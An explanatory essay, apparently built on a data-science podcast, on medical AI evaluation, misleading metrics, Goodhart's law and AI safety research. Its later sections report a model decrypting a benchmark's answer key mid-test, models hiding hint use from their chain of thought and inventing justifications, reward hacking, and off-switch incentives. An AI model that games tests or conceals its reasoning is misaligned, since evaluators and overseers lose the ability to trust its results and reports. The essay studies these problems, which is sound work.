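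A better model had the same problem, but less severely. It had an AUC of 0.994 for hip fractures and detected 98.1% of them, but only 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they may leave out one that matters. An expert can search the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Software can group cases that the model represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of cases in the higher-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the lower-error group, which would have been a strong clue. The same method revealed little on a set of bone X-rays.

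The problem persists. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information developers have about patients doesn't always identify the subgroups on which medical models fail. A developer who checks results by age and sex could easily miss failures in a group defined by the presence of a plastic tube.

### Two medical assistants in use

In a July 2020 episode, Linear Digressions asked whether two systems that analyze medical images were improving patient care. The answer was neither a no nor a resounding yes. The episode notes don't name the studies, but the descriptions fit a study of eye screening in Thailand and a study of liver cancer diagnosis at Stanford.

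Google's system in Thailand screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, and a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result within ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it.

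*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, published in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. This difference between the training scans and the nurses' images is an example of covariate shift. The system mostly gave no answer instead of a wrong one, which is safer, but patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and the visits were unnecessary.

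Other problems had nothing to do with the model's accuracy. The system sent images over the internet for analysis, and several clinics had poor connections, which kept patients waiting. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

The referral problem was also partly a workflow problem, and the researchers could ease it without retraining the model. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside patients' records before deciding on a referral. The system also helped some nurses considerably, including one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

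A later study of the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, suggests that accuracy was not the main obstacle. When the system flagged a patient, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for retina specialists. The researchers still warned that large-scale use of such a system must take local conditions and workflow into account.

The liver study examined what happens when a doctor receives a model's advice. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) built an assistant to distinguish two liver cancers, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is a common option for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma. Eleven pathologists each diagnosed the same 80 slides twice, at least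 two weeks apart, with the assistant's help on half the slides each time.

The pathologists were right 89.8% of the time without help and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Kiani and colleagues found a significant gain among nine of them, but that analysis left out the two pathologists who didn't fit an experience category, and the combined accuracy of those two was lower with help.

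The small average change hid two large, opposite effects. Correct advice multiplied a pathologist's odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3, and wrong advice cut them to about a quarter. Suppose a pathologist working alone has a 90% chance of getting a slide right. Correct advice would raise that to about 97%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 70%. Wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

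Dataset shift may also have played a part, though the evidence is weak. The model was right on 88.5% of slides from the public collection that supplied its training data, and on 84.2% of those from Stanford. But the higher figure comes from only 26 slides, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 84.6%.

A stronger reason to expect shift is that the Stanford test used equal numbers of the two cancers, while in practice about 70% of liver cancers are hepatocellular carcinomas and 15% are cholangiocarcinomas. If the model recognised each type 84% of the time, its diagnoses of cholangiocarcinoma would be right 84% of the time in the study, but only about 53% of the time among patients who had the two cancers in those proportions. This change in how common each class is is called label shift, and a doctor who had read only the study's accuracy figure would trust a diagnosis of cholangiocarcinoma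 too much.

### The same gap with chatbots

The show's question of whether a good test score leads to better care now applies to medical chatbots. A randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, described in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, gave language models and members of the public realistic medical scenarios. The models alone identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models alone also chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

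Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributed the poor results to the way volunteers prompted the chatbots. The problem is partly a workflow failure, like those in the Thai clinics, and partly a shift in the inputs, because a worried person describes symptoms differently from someone writing a test case. A 2026 commentary in the BMJ adds that real patients' symptoms fit several conditions more often than those in constructed cases, which usually have a right answer. The study used older models than the best of December 2026, and a newer chatbot might do better by asking people for the details they leave out.

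## What happens when a model is rewarded for the measure instead of the aim?

Sometimes a score misleads because it measures the wrong thing, and wider testing doesn't fix that. In "Data scientists: beware of simple metrics", released on 5 January 2020, Linear Digressions discussed popular measures of success that reveal little about whether a model solves the real problem. The episode's notes link to the paper on hidden stratification, in which a good average hid poor results for untreated patients, and to an essay by Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai.

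### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Thomas (2019) points out in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that most metrics are proxies. A school that wants good teachers might measure test scores, and a city that wants less crime might count arrests. One of her examples is a study that searched medical records for predictors of stroke. Some of the best predictors, including accidental injuries, colonoscopies and benign breast lumps, made no medical sense. The records covered only strokes that a doctor had diagnosed and coded, so the model was largely picking out people who used a lot of health care.

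That measure was a poor proxy from the start, even though nobody had manipulated it. Goodhart's law instead describes proxies that get worse once people aim at them. Essay-grading software, for instance, grades mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, which probably go with good writing as long as nobody is writing for the software. But computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scored well. Managers at the bank Wells Fargo took the number of products each customer held as a sign of a lasting relationship and pressed staff to raise it, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

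Choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose the time people spend on a video depends equally on how much they value it and how compulsive it is, and that the two are unrelated. If a site promotes the most-watched of 1,000 videos, that video will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in both value and compulsiveness. The most valued video would be about 3.2 above average in value. Choosing by viewing time still beats choosing at random, but half of the top video's lead in viewing time comes from compulsiveness.

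Google treated hours watched on YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, argued that this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who distrust the rest of the media keep watching. The problem gets worse if producers learn that it is easier to keep viewers watching compulsively than to make them happy.

Thomas chose her cases to illustrate harm, so they don't show how often metrics mislead. She didn't want to abolish metrics, but recommended using several without merging them into one score, and involving the people they affect. She thought teachers could have predicted what would happen when schools judged them mainly on test scores.

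### How Google measured the cost of more advertising

A measure can also mislead because people take months to react to a change. In "Optimizing for the short-term vs. the long-term" (23 December 2019), Linear Digressions gave the example of a website that adds more advertisements. Clicks rise at first, but visitors gradually learn to ignore the ads.

Suppose a search page shows two ads and people click each on 2% of searches, so 1,000 searches bring 40 clicks. Adding a third ad raises the total to 60, a 50% gain in a week-long test. If people then become 40% less likely to click any ad, the total falls to 36, fewer than with two ads.

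The episode covered a Google study of this effect, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015). Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which one group of users sees the old page and another sees the new one. Running the test for months isn't enough, because the final difference mixes the immediate effect of the extra ads with whatever users have learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, described two ways to separate them:

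- After the test, show both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they saw before.
- During the test, show the new page to a fresh random set of users each day, and compare them with the group that has seen it all along. On any given day both see the same page, and only their histories differ.

Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If half of such a change took six weeks, only about 11% of it would happen during a one-week test. Whether willingness rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen. Google could measure that quality quickly, so it could predict long-term effects from short tests. However, each data point used to make the predictions came from a study lasting about three months, and Hohnhold and colleagues warned that having so few data points made overfitting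 a serious risk.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers reported benefits for both users and the business. This is Google's account of its own decision, but the decision would have been expensive if the measurements had been badly wrong.

Google had found a better proxy and could check it because users kept coming back. That check wouldn't work for a system whose first serious mistake is irreversible.

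### Should a machine be sure of its goal?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the usual way of building AI is at fault, not just the choice of metric. His interview on Linear Digressions on 13 April 2020 was the show's clearest early link to AI safety. According to the show, the interview covered his book *Human Compatible*, including why he takes runaway AI seriously and how researchers might reformulate AI to prevent it.

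Russell objects to giving a machine a fixed objective. People can rarely write down everything they care about, and a machine that treats an incomplete list as complete will sacrifice whatever is missing from it. Such a machine also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective while off. He proposes that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences, remain uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

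Uncertainty could make a machine easier to correct. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would welcome this, a benefit of 10, and a 40% chance that the papers matter, a loss of 12. Throwing them out at once is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12), or 1.2 on average. Letting the owner stop it when the papers matter is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves the owner in control.

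One objection is that this incentive fades as the robot learns. Once it is 99.9% sure that the owner doesn't want the papers, checking is worth only 0.012. Even a slight loss from waiting outweighs that, so the robot will go ahead without checking, even if it is wrong. Defenders can answer that a robot with good grounds for its confidence will seldom do harm, and that designers can prevent false confidence by starting it with a very wide range of possible preferences. The disagreement is then about whether designers can make the range wide enough. If it doesn't include what the owner wants, more evidence may only make the robot surer of a wrong answer.

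Chatbots already learn part of their objective from people. Linear Digressions covered the method in February 2026, when it discussed the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward, so the reward is still a proxy for what people want.

### Finding the answer key

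"Benchmark Bank Heist", released on 6 April 2026, is about a model that got a right answer without doing the intended task. The test was BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that measures how well models find obscure facts on the web. According to Malone's notes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that it was taking a test, found the test's encrypted data, decrypted it and returned the answer.

Opus 4.6 searched for the answers during the test, whereas in ordinary benchmark contamination a model has seen them beforehand. A developer therefore could not have prevented this by cleaning the training data. Whether it counts as cheating depends partly on the instructions. If a model is told only to find an answer online, taking one from the answer key arguably follows them. But the benchmark's makers wanted to measure research, and a correct answer taken from the key doesn't show that the model can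 do it.

### Does written reasoning reveal a shortcut?

A tester can catch a shortcut like this by reading the model's reasoning, if the reasoning mentions it. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In the notes to "Unfaithful Chain of Thought" (13 April 2026), Malone compared unfaithful reasoning to the way people, according to research, often decide first and construct their reasons afterwards.

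The episode's notes link to two studies. The earlier one is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added misleading cues to reasoning questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

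Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on two models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For a group of hints that included an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

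In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of questions. In most versions, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often made up an argument for the wrong answer. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen excellent results, and reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed that they were using the hint.

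Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint as Anthropic. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The type of training predicted this rate better than the model's size did.

The result also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working and 28.6% of their final answers. These percentages are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it could easily change the order of those in between.

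Some researchers think these tests use the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, the evaluation group METR suggested treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, and doubted that most safety analyses need a complete account of every step.

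A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so the hint may never appear on the scratchpad. A complicated plan to deceive someone might be much harder to carry out without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning and that harder tasks might make monitoring easier. The low percentages are therefore good evidence that a model may have taken a simple shortcut even when its explanation doesn't mention one, but weaker evidence about elaborate schemes.

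### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A model that games its reward fails in the same direction again and again. "The Hot Mess of AI (Mis-)Alignment", released on 23 March 2026, is about research suggesting that advanced models may fail more erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

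Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistake and 100% if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and four models each try it four times:

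| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| D | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Models A and B are equally inaccurate, but A behaves as if it were aiming at 13, while B has no consistent target. Model D is by far the most accurate of the four, but by this measure it is as incoherent as B.

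Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this split to science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, leading models in the summer of 2025. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have caused this pattern. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one.

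In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as expected from theory, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

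Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with almost no error, like model D in the table, can still count as highly incoherent. Such a model might pursue a harmful goal very competently. He also thought the paper overstated its results on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made less incoherent errors on four of five groups of questions.

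He also objected to an experiment in which small models imitated a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. The smaller models had more bias, but he attributed this to a lack of ability, which is weak evidence about whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

In a reply, the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. The finding about longer reasoning is better supported, but it describes the mix of errors, not how harmful they are.

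The paper also allows for the opposite worry, that training teaches models to game the grading by rewarding them for high scores instead of for helping people.

Hägele and colleagues measured errors on tasks where they believed the training objective was sound. They wrote that if the objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. In the table's terms, suppose people want 10 but the reward is highest at 13. Better training will then produce model A, and more capable models will reach 13 more reliably. They therefore concluded that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals had become relatively more important.

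Anthropic researchers deliberately created a small example of such a failure by rewarding models for wrong answers. If one of those models chose the rewarded wrong answer on 99 of 100 attempts at the same question, bias would account for about 99% of its error.
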